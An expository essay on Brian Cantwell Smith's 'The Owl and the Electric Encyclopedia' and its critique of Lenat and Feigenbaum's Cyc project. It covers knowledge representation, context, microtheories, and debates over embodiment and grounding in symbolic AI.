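# Brian Cantwell Smith's "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia": his critique of Lenat, Feigenbaum and the Cyc project

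## What Lenat and Feigenbaum claimed

"The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" is an essay by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith about what a machine would need in order to know things. It appeared in 1991 in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, directly after the paper it criticised, "On the Thresholds of Knowledge" by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum. Lenat and Feigenbaum held that artificial intelligence (AI) lacked knowledge more than anything else, especially the everyday knowledge that people never bother to write down. They thought a team could enter enough of it into a computer by hand in about ten years. Lenat had begun this work in 1984, in a project he called Cyc.

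Lenat ran Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and had earlier written AM and Eurisko, two programs that searched for new concepts on their own. Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, had helped build Dendral, an early expert system for chemistry. Smith had written his MIT dissertation on 3-LISP, a programming language in which a program can reason about its own operations, and had then joined Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Lucy Suchman, a colleague there, recalls in the University of Toronto's *In Memoriam* for Smith, who died in 2025, that he "was always a philosopher at heart".

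The exchange belongs to a special volume on the foundations of AI, which grew out of a workshop at MIT. Nils Nilsson's draft of *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (1987), another contribution, dates the workshop to June 1987. The grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes a plan for eight sessions, in each of which a founder of one approach would set out its principles and limits and an influential commentator would then criticise it. The contents list in dblp's *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 47* shows the same pairing in print, with a response by Lawrence Birnbaum to Nilsson's case for logic and 38 pages by Smith in response to Lenat and Feigenbaum's 66. In the volume's opening essay, *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, Kirsh (1991) traces the dispute to Lenat and Feigenbaum's assumption that researchers could work out which concepts a mind needs and leave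 for separate study how anything comes to grasp a concept. Smith's reply argues against separating the two questions.

A ten-page version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) appeared in the proceedings of an AI conference four years before the journal version. It already contains the principles, the thresholds and the forecast, and the quotations here come from it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had persuaded Kirsh to invite the paper to the workshop. In a letter to Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), he congratulated them on a draft and then listed his objections.

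### Why expert systems failed outside their specialty

An expert system solves problems in one narrow field by applying if/then rules that its builders have drawn from human practitioners. Mycin, for example, helped to diagnose blood infections. Panton and colleagues, looking back on the history of Cyc, call such programs AI's major success story of the early 1970s, but say their limitations quickly became obvious. The programs were usually described as brittle, because they did as well as a good practitioner inside their specialty but failed completely just outside it. Lenat and Feigenbaum suggested that a skin-disease program, given the description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, might diagnose measles.

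Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, an early account of the project, traced brittleness to an illusion in people who read a program's rules. Suppose a medical program has the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, then the patient has x. The rule looks sensible to us because we know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program has only labels, and the rule would work the same if its terms were F083 and F002. So the program cannot infer that the patient might have misheard or lied. Its builders have to think of each exception themselves, usually after a wrong diagnosis.

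### Knowledge in place of search

Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted to explain the success of these programs as well as the failure. They defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks to an observer like an immense space of possibilities. A program can find one by searching the space or by knowing in advance where not to look. According to their *knowledge principle*, a system that performs very well does so "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". This knowledge includes facts and concepts about the field, as well as its methods, models, metaphors and heuristics (rules of thumb).

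McCarthy objected that everybody had always accepted the need for knowledge of the domain, and that Lenat and Feigenbaum must have meant something stronger. They did make a stronger claim, by using the words "primarily" and "specific". They claimed that only a small part of what an expert knows will carry over to other fields without losing most of its power, so no general method of reasoning, however clever, can replace that knowledge.

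Their best evidence was Dendral, which works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory data. The formula C20H43N gives the atoms in a molecule (twenty carbon, forty-three hydrogen, one nitrogen) but not which atoms bond to each other. The 1987 version of their paper lists how many candidate structures remained after the program's builders added each source of knowledge.

| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left |
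|---|---|
| Topology (the limits of three-dimensional space) | 42,867,912 |
| Valences (how many bonds each kind of atom forms) | 14,715,814 |
| Heuristics for reading the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| Chemistry from first principles | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data | 1 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum could have made more of the last two rows. Reasoning from the first principles of chemistry removed about a sixth of the remaining candidates. A set of narrow rules about the output of one kind of instrument then cut more than a million candidates to one, which supports their emphasis on *specific* knowledge. Some of the credit must go to the new measurements, since rules for reading NMR data need the data to work on. Still, the comparison with brute force holds up well. Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that one might get the same reduction from faster search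 by stringing together 43 million processors by 1995, when in 1965 one could already talk to the chemists who solved such problems routinely. Other expert systems gave similar evidence. Mycin and R1, a program in use at the computer maker DEC, both reasoned by simple, exhaustive chaining from rule to rule, so whatever power they had must have come from the rules.

Lenat and Feigenbaum sketched a program's performance as a curve that rises with the amount it knows, and marked three thresholds on it. At the *well-formedness threshold*, the program knows just enough to state the problem. Each new piece of knowledge then improves performance more than the one before, up to the *competence threshold*, the level of a typical practitioner. Knowledge added beyond competence helps mostly with rare cases, and at the *total expert threshold* the program can handle almost all of those. Human experts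 fall somewhere between competence and total expertise. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules suffice for competence in many useful tasks, and that as many again take a program much of the way to total expertise. If that is right, it explains why companies could build thousands of expert systems. Lenat and Feigenbaum report no measurements for the curve, and they do not say how to measure an "amount known" that includes metaphors as well as facts.

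### What form the knowledge takes

Lenat and Feigenbaum also propose the *explicit knowledge principle*, that much of an intelligent system's knowledge "needs to be represented explicitly", though compiled forms may exist beside it. Knowledge is explicit when a program stores it as a statement the program can examine, and compiled when it exists only as a procedure that runs. Their argument comes from experience building expert systems. Experts cannot recite their rules in advance, but they can spot and correct a program's mistakes, and most of the rules accumulate through these corrections. Nobody can foresee how a later rule will need to use an earlier one. If the earlier rule is a statement, other rules can check it, debug it, generalise from it or draw an analogy to it. Kirsh quotes Nilsson in support of much the same view, but treats how many skills could rely on compiled knowledge alone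 as an empirical question.

The boldest statement in the 1987 version is the "Knowledge is All There Is" hypothesis, according to which a machine can behave intelligently without any sophisticated control structure that researchers have yet to discover. A control structure is the part of a program that decides what to do next. Lenat and Feigenbaum had two reasons to think AI needed no new one. They believed researchers already understood deduction, induction, analogy and other kinds of reasoning well enough for knowledge to be the bottleneck. They also argued that a reasoning strategy is itself knowledge, so it can be stored with everything else. The program would pick a strategy, apply it for a while, monitor its progress, and switch when other stored knowledge indicated that it should.

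McCarthy tested this with the example of a horse at a birthday party. A program has one *frame* (a record of a concept, with labelled slots for its properties) for horses and another for children's parties, with nothing connecting them. If someone proposes to bring a horse and give the children rides, the program must work out whether the horse is suitable for children of that age, what the others will do while one of them rides, and what to do about the fearful ones. This means combining facts from both frames and from others, which McCarthy thought clearly required logic or some equivalent. He found nothing about it in the draft. Lenat and Feigenbaum could answer that deduction was on their list of methods already understood, but that doesn't explain how a program is to pick the few relevant facts out of a million. In the 1987 version they put that question off, proposing to "finesse it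 for now", wait until a large program got bogged down in its searches, and then find out what people know that lets them avoid such searches.

### The case for breadth

Lenat and Feigenbaum attributed the success of expert systems to specific knowledge, and proposed the *breadth hypothesis* to address their brittleness. It holds that intelligent performance often requires a problem solver to "fall back on increasingly general knowledge", to draw an analogy with specific knowledge from a distant field, or both. They described an engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit. When detailed knowledge runs out, the engineer can fall back on general electronics, then experience with the same company's other products, then a sense of how water leaks from pipes, and finally the habit of switching a thing off and on or hitting it. An expert system for scheduling factory machines has only one level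 of detail. If someone drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people see at once that it can still mill large parts, but that a small part might fall through. The scheduling program can't reason about this because it doesn't represent base plates.

Most of this general knowledge belongs to what Lenat and Feigenbaum called *consensus reality*, the things that everyone knows and assumes everyone else knows, such as that water flows downhill and that people live for one continuous stretch of time. People rely on it constantly to understand language. "The box is in the pen" and "The ink is in the pen" have the same grammar, but a reader who knows the usual sizes of boxes and pens can tell that the first pen is an enclosure and the second is a writing implement.

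Lenat had reason to doubt that a machine could pick all this up by reading or learn it from experience. AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics for developing them, and it surprised him hundreds of times. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields. But both would then "run out of steam", as Yuxi Liu wrote in a history of Cyc (2025). Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed how little the programs knew at the start, and compared them to a campfire too far from the trees to start a blaze. They argued that a learner picks up new things at the edge of what it already knows, so one that knows little will learn slowly. Reading has the same difficulty, because a program that cannot tell one kind of pen from the other cannot learn much from a text about pens. Lenat (1995) later described the two problems as a chicken-and-egg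 relationship, and said the only way out was to "prime the pump" by writing a million axioms by hand. This is the strongest argument for Cyc, but it depends on learning from a small start really being that slow.

Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had weaker evidence for breadth than for the knowledge principle; otherwise, they wrote, they would have called it a principle too. They proposed to test it by building the system. Their general defence of this approach was the *empirical inquiry hypothesis*: intelligence is "still so poorly understood" that most of the important surprises lie ahead, so researchers will do best to put their hypotheses into programs, run them, and revise the hypotheses in light of the results. The programs must be able to behave in ways the experimenter did not expect. Lenat gave his own PUP5 as a bad example. It was a program for writing programs, but it was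 bound to produce the one program he had designed it to write, so its success taught him nothing about intelligence. AM and Eurisko could and did fail in unexpected ways. Lenat had expected computer time to limit Eurisko, but found that the limit was its lack of common sense, which led to Cyc.

### How Cyc's staff used an encyclopedia

Cyc's builders worked through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking for what the writer of each sentence had assumed the reader already knew. They had little interest in storing the encyclopedia itself. Lenat and colleagues wrote in 1985 that an online copy would be of little use, because no program of the time could get much out of raw text.

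The first article they tried was a short one on coke, the fuel. It says that coke is hard, gray and porous, that it remains when bituminous coal is heated without air, and that blast furnaces use it to extract metals from ores. The staff first put these facts into frames. Next they moved each fact up to the most general concept for which it held, so most of their smelting facts ended up under industrial or chemical processes in general. Then they listed what the article had left out. Half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke. A heating process starts at some time and stops later, usually when it has reached its goal. People run an industrial process for its immediate effect or because its products are worth more than its inputs, so, in the 1987 version's example, coke and ore must each be worth less than metal.

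Each unstated fact can depend on further unstated facts, but Lenat and colleagues reported that in practice this regress soon ended in basic facts about human motivation, economics and everyday physics. The staff also looked for knowledge that readers supply between sentences, as in "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Readers infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news, but a program has to derive this from general statements, for instance that people react only to events they are aware of and that news of famous people's deaths spreads. Finally, the staff collected questions that any reader of the article should be able to answer, and where Cyc got one wrong they added the missing fact or method.

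Broad knowledge was supposed to help in cases like the medical interview. Once someone has entered into Cyc that asking a patient about a symptom is a kind of querying, the program can look up what querying requires in general (that each party understands the other, and that the one who answers remembers correctly and wants to tell the truth) and turn each requirement into an exception to the rule. Lenat and colleagues worked through the derivation with a handful of frames. It illustrates the use of broad knowledge well, though they had picked the frames to fit the example.

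### The plan and its price

In 1985 Lenat and colleagues planned to carefully encode about 400 articles, each of a different type. Ten to fifty people would then add the other 30,000 or so by copying the nearest existing entry and editing it. Someone adding the entry for panthers, for example, would start from the one for lions. Most articles were a paragraph long, and the team estimated that the work would take about 150 person-years at a paragraph a day per person.

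The 1987 version places this in a three-stage programme for the next three decades of AI. First, people write a large, broad knowledge base by hand. Once it holds enough, the system can grow faster by reading and by absorbing databases. When it reaches the frontier of human knowledge, where there is nothing left to read, it has to learn by discovery, running its own research projects. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the hand-coding and the reading about a decade each. They forecast that a knowledge base of under a million frames would significantly improve performance, and that building it would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and roughly a decade. Cyc went on to take many times that much labour.

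A million sounds like very little, and they expected readers to take it as an insult. They justified it with three estimates:

- From Cyc: 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each, which makes 900,000.
- From EDR, a Japanese project to build an electronic dictionary: 200,000 words, with one frame per word for each of a few languages.
- From the AI researcher Marvin Minsky: four new entries in long-term memory per hour from birth to adulthood. Over the 200,000 hours that the authors counted up to age 21, that makes 800,000.

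Lenat and Feigenbaum called the three estimates independent, but their agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they count different things and each gets close to a million through a multiplier that somebody had to guess. At ten memories an hour, for example, Minsky's figure becomes two million. They also mentioned two methods that give much larger numbers, counting neurons and synapses and counting the pixels in mental images, but set both aside, saying that nobody knew what such numbers meant. They guessed that a useful system would need only 20 to 50 percent of the million, assuming that good analogies are spread evenly over everything people know. They acknowledged that this assumption might be false and said that building the knowledge base was the way to find out.

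Lenat and Feigenbaum called the evidence for the knowledge principle and the empirical inquiry hypothesis overwhelming, and the evidence for the breadth hypothesis strong. They said the three-stage programme had "a moderate basis", and claimed only suggestive evidence that it could be carried out before the year 2000. They were betting the rest of their working lives on the principles behind the programme.

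## Smith's objection that knowledge and representation are left unexplained

Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated how many frames a mind needs, but the 1987 version of their paper contains no account of what makes a frame knowledge of anything. They relied on the *physical symbol system hypothesis* of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, to account for how a structure inside a computer can stand for something outside it, and they called this hypothesis "really an article of faith". According to the hypothesis, a digital computer can act intelligently by representing objects, actions and relationships as connected structures of symbols and applying procedures to those structures.

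Smith's reply challenged this assumption. As Kirsh describes the argument, having a concept may require a large background of skills in reasoning, perceiving and acting. If it does, most of the work in AI may lie in understanding how concepts refer to things and how a system uses them, rather than in listing concepts and their axioms, as Cyc's staff were doing.

Smith had already stated this assumption in a form that researchers still use. Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023), in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, quote it as the field's central hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, any mechanical intelligence will have components that outside observers naturally read as statements of what it knows. Those components will also cause the behaviour that shows the knowledge, through their form and regardless of what anyone takes them to mean. So a program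 containing the statement "water flows downhill" operates on the form of the symbols, and observers connect them with water. The hypothesis does not explain what would make that connection the machine's own. Delgrande and colleagues think any general theory of intelligence needs explicit representations, but they concede that whether general intelligence has to be knowledge-based "remains an open question".

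### Smith against two schools

In February 1990, before the exchange appeared in print, McCarthy wrote a note called *Conciliating approaches to AI* for Lenat and his collaborator R. V. Guha. He found Smith's article polemical and took it as a criticism of both Lenat and Feigenbaum's approach and his own, which used formal logic. He counted Smith among the proponents of a third approach, the situated approach, which ties the meaning of a representation to the circumstances of its use.

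The first two schools had real disagreements but also some common ground. Logicists wrote the facts of a domain as sentences of formal logic and studied what followed from them. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought this brought in mathematics too early, and mocked the hope that "we could axiomatize the world, and deduce everything". They preferred frames, and added a new kind of slot when something was awkward to represent. But McCarthy noted that Cyc had recently taken on more logic, and Lenat and Feigenbaum had remarked that logic and frames both rely on "a judicious dividing up of the world".

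Both schools left it to the designer to divide up the world. Kirsh points out that Nilsson used "conceptualization" to mean the designer's best guess at a structure of objects, functions and relations close enough to the real world for the machine's purposes. Kirsh distinguishes the concepts the designer has from the concepts the machine has, and both from the way someone encodes them. A symbol called PEN in a computer's memory is evidence that the designer has the concept, but the machine needs more than the symbol to have it too. Someone who knows that the pen is on the desk must at least be able to think of the pen on something else, or of something else on the desk. They must also be able to reason with the concept and connect it with actual pens through perception and action.

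Lenat had made a similar point about the bare labels in expert systems, and he proposed adding more statements. This helps, because each statement that connects PEN with ink, writing or a typical size narrows what the symbol could stand for, and a large enough network of statements would support much of the reasoning Kirsh asks for. But the added statements also consist of labels, so people still have to supply the link between the network and the things it describes.

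### What "explicit" means

The explicit knowledge principle depends on a distinction between what a system states and what it merely does. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, shows how hard this distinction is to draw, using the example of a program that diagnoses faulty appliances. Suppose the program has stored the fact that an unplugged appliance won't start. Given a toaster that won't start, it has to work out that it should check the plug. Suppose instead it has stored a rule: if the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in. The program no longer has to work this out, so it will be faster and make different mistakes. Finally, suppose the rule is an instruction in the program itself. The program still checks the plug, but it has no statement about plugs that it could use as a premise or give up in light of evidence. Cummins compares this program to a rubber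 band, which stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching.

One can't always tell these cases apart by looking for the rule inside the computer. The rule may well be stored on disk as text, which a second program, the interpreter, reads and carries out. Cummins argues that the rule is then represented to the interpreter, while the diagnostic program only executes it. So whether a rule is explicit depends on which system one is asking about.

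Information can also be present without being stated. If a program always verifies the power supply before it tests the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine when it reaches them, though nothing in its memory states this. Similarly, a visitor can reach Cummins's house by following directions like "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue station wagon", which don't state where the house is. That information lies partly in the streets and the parked cars.

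Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, adds a distinction between fitting a rule and having one. A program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may equally fit the rule that pointy ears mean cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean cat. Its builders could test it on a dog with slitted pupils, but they would only learn more about its behaviour. Budding places *tacit knowledge*, a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies, between fitting a rule and stating it. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when no sentence in the system states the rule, but some structure inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. Cyc is her example of a system with explicit knowledge, meaning one that finds a stored statement and gives its answer because of that statement.

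Lenat and Feigenbaum's position is fairly defensible here. Their reasons for wanting explicit statements are close to Cummins's conditions for calling something knowledge. They asked for this form only for "much" of what a system knows, so it would be unfair to accuse them of forgetting about skills.

The word "much" makes Lenat and Feigenbaum's principle hard to test. Kirsh describes rivals who wanted far less explicit knowledge. Rosenschein and colleagues had the designer do the reasoning in advance and build only the resulting reactions into the machine. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that even the designer needed to work out the concepts first. Lenat and Feigenbaum never said how much a machine would have to do by such means to show that the principle was false.

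Cummins's distinction also limits the "Knowledge is All There Is" hypothesis, because no system can explicitly represent everything its behaviour depends on. The "standard evaluator" that was to apply the stored strategies must execute some rules it does not represent, or the system would never do anything.

### Cyc's inventory of the world

Before anyone could enter facts into Cyc, the team needed an *ontology*, an inventory of the kinds of things there are. Smith wrote that Lenat and Feigenbaum did not exactly think this problem was solved, but proposed "in a relatively modest time-period, to accomplish what others spend lives on". The philosopher Jack Copeland quotes the remark in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997) and checks it against what Lenat and Guha had published about the system. The team had spent most of its first five years on the ontology, but Copeland thought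 they had barely begun the task.

His main example is gold. Lenat and Guha defined a substance as the set of all its instances, so gold is the set of all nuggets, rings, gold teeth and other gold things. But a set depends entirely on its members. If all the gold in the universe vanished except Copeland's teeth, then by this definition the substance gold would be the set of his teeth. The definition also loses information. If gold is valuable, then Copeland's belt buckle would have been valuable had it been gold. A statement about the set of gold things implies nothing about the buckle, because the buckle isn't in the set.

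Copeland's second example, causation, is closer to Smith's complaint than his first, a bad definition of gold that the team could replace. To record that X causes Y, Cyc's staff wrote "if X then Y" and attached the label "causal". In the standard logic they used, "if X then Y" is true whenever Y is true, even if X had nothing to do with it. Suppose Freddie squashes a french fry with his fork. The statement "if Dan's foot comes down on the fry, the fry gets squashed" is then true in this sense. Since feet do squash fries, the notation allows someone to label the statement "causal", and Cyc might then reason backwards from the squashed fry to Dan's foot. Copeland concluded that Cyc had no account of what a person knows when they know that one thing causes another. Cyc had only the label, which was attached by staff who already understood causation.

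### Local consistency

Lenat and Feigenbaum asked for a knowledge base with local consistency, which they called *coherence*. They did not want one that was consistent throughout, and doubted that anyone could build it. They pointed out that physicists made progress for decades with contradictory wave and particle models of light. They pictured knowledge as a set of self-supporting buttes (steep, isolated hills), so that a fault in one need not bring down the rest. A system that inferred a contradiction should "just back up a bit and continue on", much as it would after any dead end in a search.

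So one can't fairly accuse them of demanding a single consistent picture of the world. Copeland accused them of the opposite, tolerating too much inconsistency. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose Cyc holds both that A is true and that A is false, and let W be the statement that the world ended ten minutes ago. From the truth of A, Cyc can infer that at least one of A and W is true. Since it also holds that A is false, it can then infer W. The same two steps would prove any other statement. If Cyc is restricted to the simpler class of formulas that its inference mechanism could fully handle, the derivation needs only one more step. Some logics block the derivation, but they typically also block inferences that one would want to keep.

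Cyc had ways of choosing between conflicting conclusions. It could trace each one back to its premises and reject the least reliable premise or, failing that, prefer the conclusion with the shorter chain of reasoning. The second method doesn't help here, because the derivation of W is so short. Lenat and Feigenbaum's advice to back up may not help either. The derivation ends in W, which looks like any other conclusion, so the system may never detect that it has used a contradiction.

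Copeland's best argument is that the breadth hypothesis conflicts with the picture of knowledge as isolated buttes. Cyc was supposed to draw on knowledge from distant fields, so conclusions reached on one butte had to be available on the others, and errors could spread with them. Copeland did not show that errors would spread. A program follows only some of the inferences open to it, and people with inconsistent beliefs don't go on to believe everything. But Lenat and Feigenbaum still needed to explain when a system should carry a conclusion from one butte to another, and the picture of isolated buttes doesn't explain this.

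### Whether building can replace the theory

Lenat and Feigenbaum had a general answer to most of these complaints in their empirical inquiry hypothesis, that theory will come from building the system and seeing what goes wrong. "Formalizing has never driven any early science along", they wrote. Biochemists design drugs with crude rules of thumb, without solving the equations of quantum mechanics for each molecule. Cyc's treatment of time, space and belief grew in a similar way. The team had not set out to work on these subjects, but kept needing them for encyclopedia and newspaper articles.

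There is good precedent for using something before explaining it, since people used thermometers for some two centuries before physicists could explain what temperature was. But two thermometers can give different readings whatever their makers believe about heat. A person judging Cyc's answer reads its symbols as words, and so assumes they have those meanings. Running Cyc can reveal that it has too few statements or bad ones, and because the statements are explicit, its builders can find out which of them produced an answer. It is much less clear how a run could reveal whether statements about water, for example, are about water for Cyc as they are for its builders. The staff made this even harder to find out by habitually treating a wrong answer as a missing fact or method.

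Copeland also thought that some repairs made while building Cyc would not last. In the well-known Yale Shooting Problem, an assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots Freda. A program needs to assume that things normally stay as they are, so it predicts that the gun will stay loaded and that Freda will stay alive. These predictions can't both be right, but the program can't determine whether Freda died or the gun somehow became unloaded. Guha's solution was to have Cyc prefer the account with the fewest changes that lack a known type of cause. Cyc contains the rule that being shot with a loaded gun causes death, so it concludes that Freda died. Copeland replied that this works only until someone adds the fact that removing the bullets unloads a gun, because then both changes have a known type of cause. This is a serious defect because Cyc's builders planned to improve the system by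 adding common sense.

Lenat and Guha gave Cyc a fifty to sixty percent chance of success, and thought that even a failure might indicate whether the symbolic approach was flawed. Copeland doubted that a failure would show this, since Cyc might fail simply because the task was too difficult, which would leave everyone "little the wiser" about the project's assumptions.

McCarthy proposed a simpler test, in which critics of an approach look for the easiest problem it can't solve and its supporters then try to solve it. He thought the shooting puzzle had advanced the logic approach in this way, and that his own puzzle about Wellington hearing of Napoleon's death had been useful to Cyc. He asked Smith or anyone else who favoured the situated approach for the simplest problem that required it. This was a fair request, because if Smith's questions about meaning made no difference to what a system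 could do, Cyc's builders had little reason to stop and answer them.

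## Smith's case for context and participation, and the reply

Cyc's staff were writing down what encyclopedia writers assume their readers know. But some of what a reader brings to a text may depend on perceiving and acting rather than on further statements. On Kirsh's reading, Smith refused to treat perception and action as a separate subject.

An example from Lenat's *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998), a technical report on Cyc, helps to show what might be missing. Readers of the sentence "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips" infer that Fred wants potato chips, not wood chips, that he is a customer in a restaurant, that he is a few feet from the waiter, and that he expects a single portion within minutes. Lenat lists nearly twenty such inferences. All of them could be statements in a knowledge base, and a reader can draw them years later in another country. The waiter needs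 much of the same knowledge, but he also has to pick Fred out in the room, hear him over the noise, and bring the chips before Fred loses patience.

Unlike the reader, who has only a description, the waiter is *embedded* in the situation, meaning that he is located in it and causally connected to the people and things he is thinking about. He also *participates* in it by perceiving and acting.

Three claims are easy to confuse here: that the meaning or truth of a statement varies with context, that a system must perceive and act in the world if its symbols are to mean anything to it, and that it needs a body. One can accept some without the others. Cyc's builders came to accept the claim about context while rejecting the one about bodies. A program that runs a power station acts on the world without having a body in any ordinary sense.

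### Contexts in Cyc

Cyc's builders took up context because the single flat knowledge base they had used for five years became harder to add to as it grew. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, they divided the knowledge base into hundreds of contexts, or *microtheories*. Each contained the statements that were true in it and the assumptions on which those statements depended. In his 1995 article, Lenat explained that everyday statements are true only by default, and that some are wrong during heart surgery, for example. One context therefore included the assumptions that everyone involved was more or less healthy, sane and sighted, that nobody was a baby, and that there was enough light.

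Lenat listed about thirty assumptions behind the rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella." For example, the person must have a free hand, be about to go outdoors, and not be running a marathon. The wind must be weaker than a hurricane. Umbrellas must exist, in a culture that uses them against rain, and the rain must not be the ammonia rain of Venus. Repeating all this in every rule about the weather would be tedious, so the builders attached shared assumptions to the microtheory.

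To use a statement outside its own microtheory, Cyc has to *lift* it, which may mean adding assumptions to it. For example, the Heaven's Gate cult believed that a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. A *New York Times* editorial could not assert this, but it could say that if the cult's beliefs are right, a UFO is hiding behind the comet. This gives Cyc's builders part of an answer to Copeland's objection about the isolated buttes, since a conclusion can safely be moved from one to another if its assumptions are moved with it. In the first version, however, lifting took so much computation that the builders permitted only trivial cases, and they had little incentive to write the assumptions down.

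In 1998 Lenat proposed describing each context by its position on twelve dimensions. They include time, type of time (such as "just after eating"), place, type of place, culture, topic, level of detail, and who believes the content or wants it to be true. He had listed over a hundred possible dimensions and repeatedly merged the two most closely related until no two were closely related. Ten positions on each dimension would define a trillion contexts without anyone having to create and name each one by hand.

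Cyc therefore ended up with a fairly rich treatment of context, and it would be unfair to say that its builders ignored the subject. Smith had written his reply by February 1990, when they had barely begun this work. Lenat also conceded that the work could never be complete: "We can never fully explicate all assumptions underlying the knowledge we express." His remedy was to wait until a missing assumption caused a wrong answer and then add it, much as programmers fix bugs.

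People can't list all their assumptions either, so this concession alone doesn't show that Cyc's approach was wrong. But people often don't need the list. Someone standing at the door with a wheelbarrow can see the rain and feel that both hands are full. They don't need to have stored the fact that an umbrella takes a free hand, because they will find this out when they reach for one. A system that works only from descriptions must already have the relevant fact or be given it.

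### A question about "now"

One way to deal with context is to write it into the statement. "Bill Clinton is the President of the USA" is true in 1997 and false in 1900. But Lenat pointed out that "Bill Clinton is the President of the USA during 1997" is true at all times, although it was irrelevant to anyone in 1900. Encyclopedias do the same thing when they give a date instead of writing "now". This works well except when someone needs to know the current date, which a dated statement can't tell them.

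In an invented example, one microtheory records that Socrates is alive in 420 BC, and another that he is dead in 1991. Someone types "Is Socrates alive now?" Cyc has an answer for each date, but it has to determine which microtheory describes the present. It might do so by reasoning that anyone who types a question into a computer must live long after Socrates. Such reasoning won't help if the question is whether a library that closes at six is still open.

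Someone could add "It is now twenty to six", but it would be false a minute later. They could add "At twenty to six on 3 May 1991, it is twenty to six", which will stay true but doesn't help. Adding more statements of either sort doesn't solve the problem. Lenat suggested that if a question leaves its context open, the proper answer is a set of pairs, each giving a context and the answer that holds in it. So "Who's president of the USA?" would get dozens of answers, each with its dates. An almanac has the same list, which is useful to people because they know what year it is and can find the right line.

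This may be the sort of simple problem McCarthy had asked Smith for. It also has a simple solution: the program can read the computer's clock. The clock is right because an oscillator keeps it in step with passing time, not because of anything in the knowledge base. If this is all that embedding involves, Cyc's builders could have added it easily.

A clock would probably not have satisfied Smith, if Kirsh describes his argument correctly. A clock connects the system to the present time, but "here", "this pen" and "the man at table four" each need their own connection. People also act on the time. Someone who wants a book and realises that it is twenty to six will hurry to the library, whereas a program that can only print the time can't do much with the right answer.

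Kirsh makes a similar point about space. He says that knowing his glasses are "over there", on his right, consists in being disposed to turn and reach in certain ways. A position in public space can't replace "over there", because the phrase can also refer to a place in a virtual world he is exploring with a data glove. He thinks the problem extends to common-sense theories. A microtheory of liquids is supposed to help explain why people upend bottles to empty them, but people understand upending partly through their own movements, and they can upend a bottle in a virtual world too.

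A defender of Cyc could answer that a virtual world only needs another set of coordinates. Those coordinates would let a program locate the bottle, but reaching for it would still require converting them into movements of a particular hand, a skill that Cyc's statements could describe but not supply.

Lenat knew that speakers rely on the situation they are in. He listed seven kinds of context that people share in conversation, and said his report was mainly about two: general knowledge of the world and common-sense rules of thumb. The other five include what the speakers have just said, their history together, and their current situation, with their roles and immediate goals. He left these to a separate theory of conversation. He therefore recognized embedding but assumed that he could work out the knowledge first and deal with the speakers' situation later, and Smith objected to this kind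 of separation.

### Describing perception without perceiving

Lenat and Feigenbaum anticipated part of the objection in 1987. They listed perceptual and motor tasks among those for which their principles might be "inapplicable or even harmful". They proposed to describe perception, emotion and motion in enough detail for Cyc to understand people doing these things and to reason simply about them. The articles they were encoding would determine how much detail was needed. Cyc would not be able to see, but it might work out that a person in a dark room could trip over a step.

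This is a reasonable plan for a system whose job is to understand texts. People often reason well about skills they don't have. For example, someone who has never flown a plane can work out why a pilot wants a clear view of the runway. But they can draw on their own experience of looking and steering, while Cyc would have only descriptions.

One of Lenat and Feigenbaum's own examples suggests that this difference is important. It is a *Wall Street Journal* story about a "legal battle" between Texaco and Pennzoil, in which a court ruling was "pushing" Texaco towards the "brink" of bankruptcy. They observed that almost every sentence in a newspaper is full of such metaphors, which eventually "bottom out" in physical notions such as up, down, inside, pain and cold. They used this to argue that understanding language requires even more knowledge than people think, but it could equally support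 the view that understanding language requires a body. Their best reply would be that a reader only needs to know that someone on a brink is close to a fall and that falls do damage, both of which Cyc could store as statements. That is probably enough to follow the story, but it doesn't settle whether Cyc would understand what falling is or only how the word relates to other words.

Lenat rejected the demand for a body outright in the 1991 debate and for decades afterwards. He held that a body was neither necessary nor sufficient for *grounding* a knowledge base, or connecting its symbols with the things they stand for. He regarded the emphasis on bodies as a kind of mysticism that would only delay AI. He was clearly right that a body isn't sufficient, since a washing machine has sensors and moving parts but no concept of laundry. His argument that a body isn't necessary relied on the physical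 symbol system hypothesis. Someone who doubts that a computer's symbols can be about things without bodily connections to them has no reason to accept that hypothesis.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 paper contains a better reply, although they didn't present it as one. They predicted that people and computers would work together as colleagues, each doing what they did best, until it hardly mattered which of them had supplied an idea. They wrote that it would then be inaccurate to think of intelligence as being "in the program". On this view, Cyc might not need to participate in the world, because its users already do. The person asking about the library can look at the clock, and the engineer asking about a milling machine can look at the hole in its base plate.

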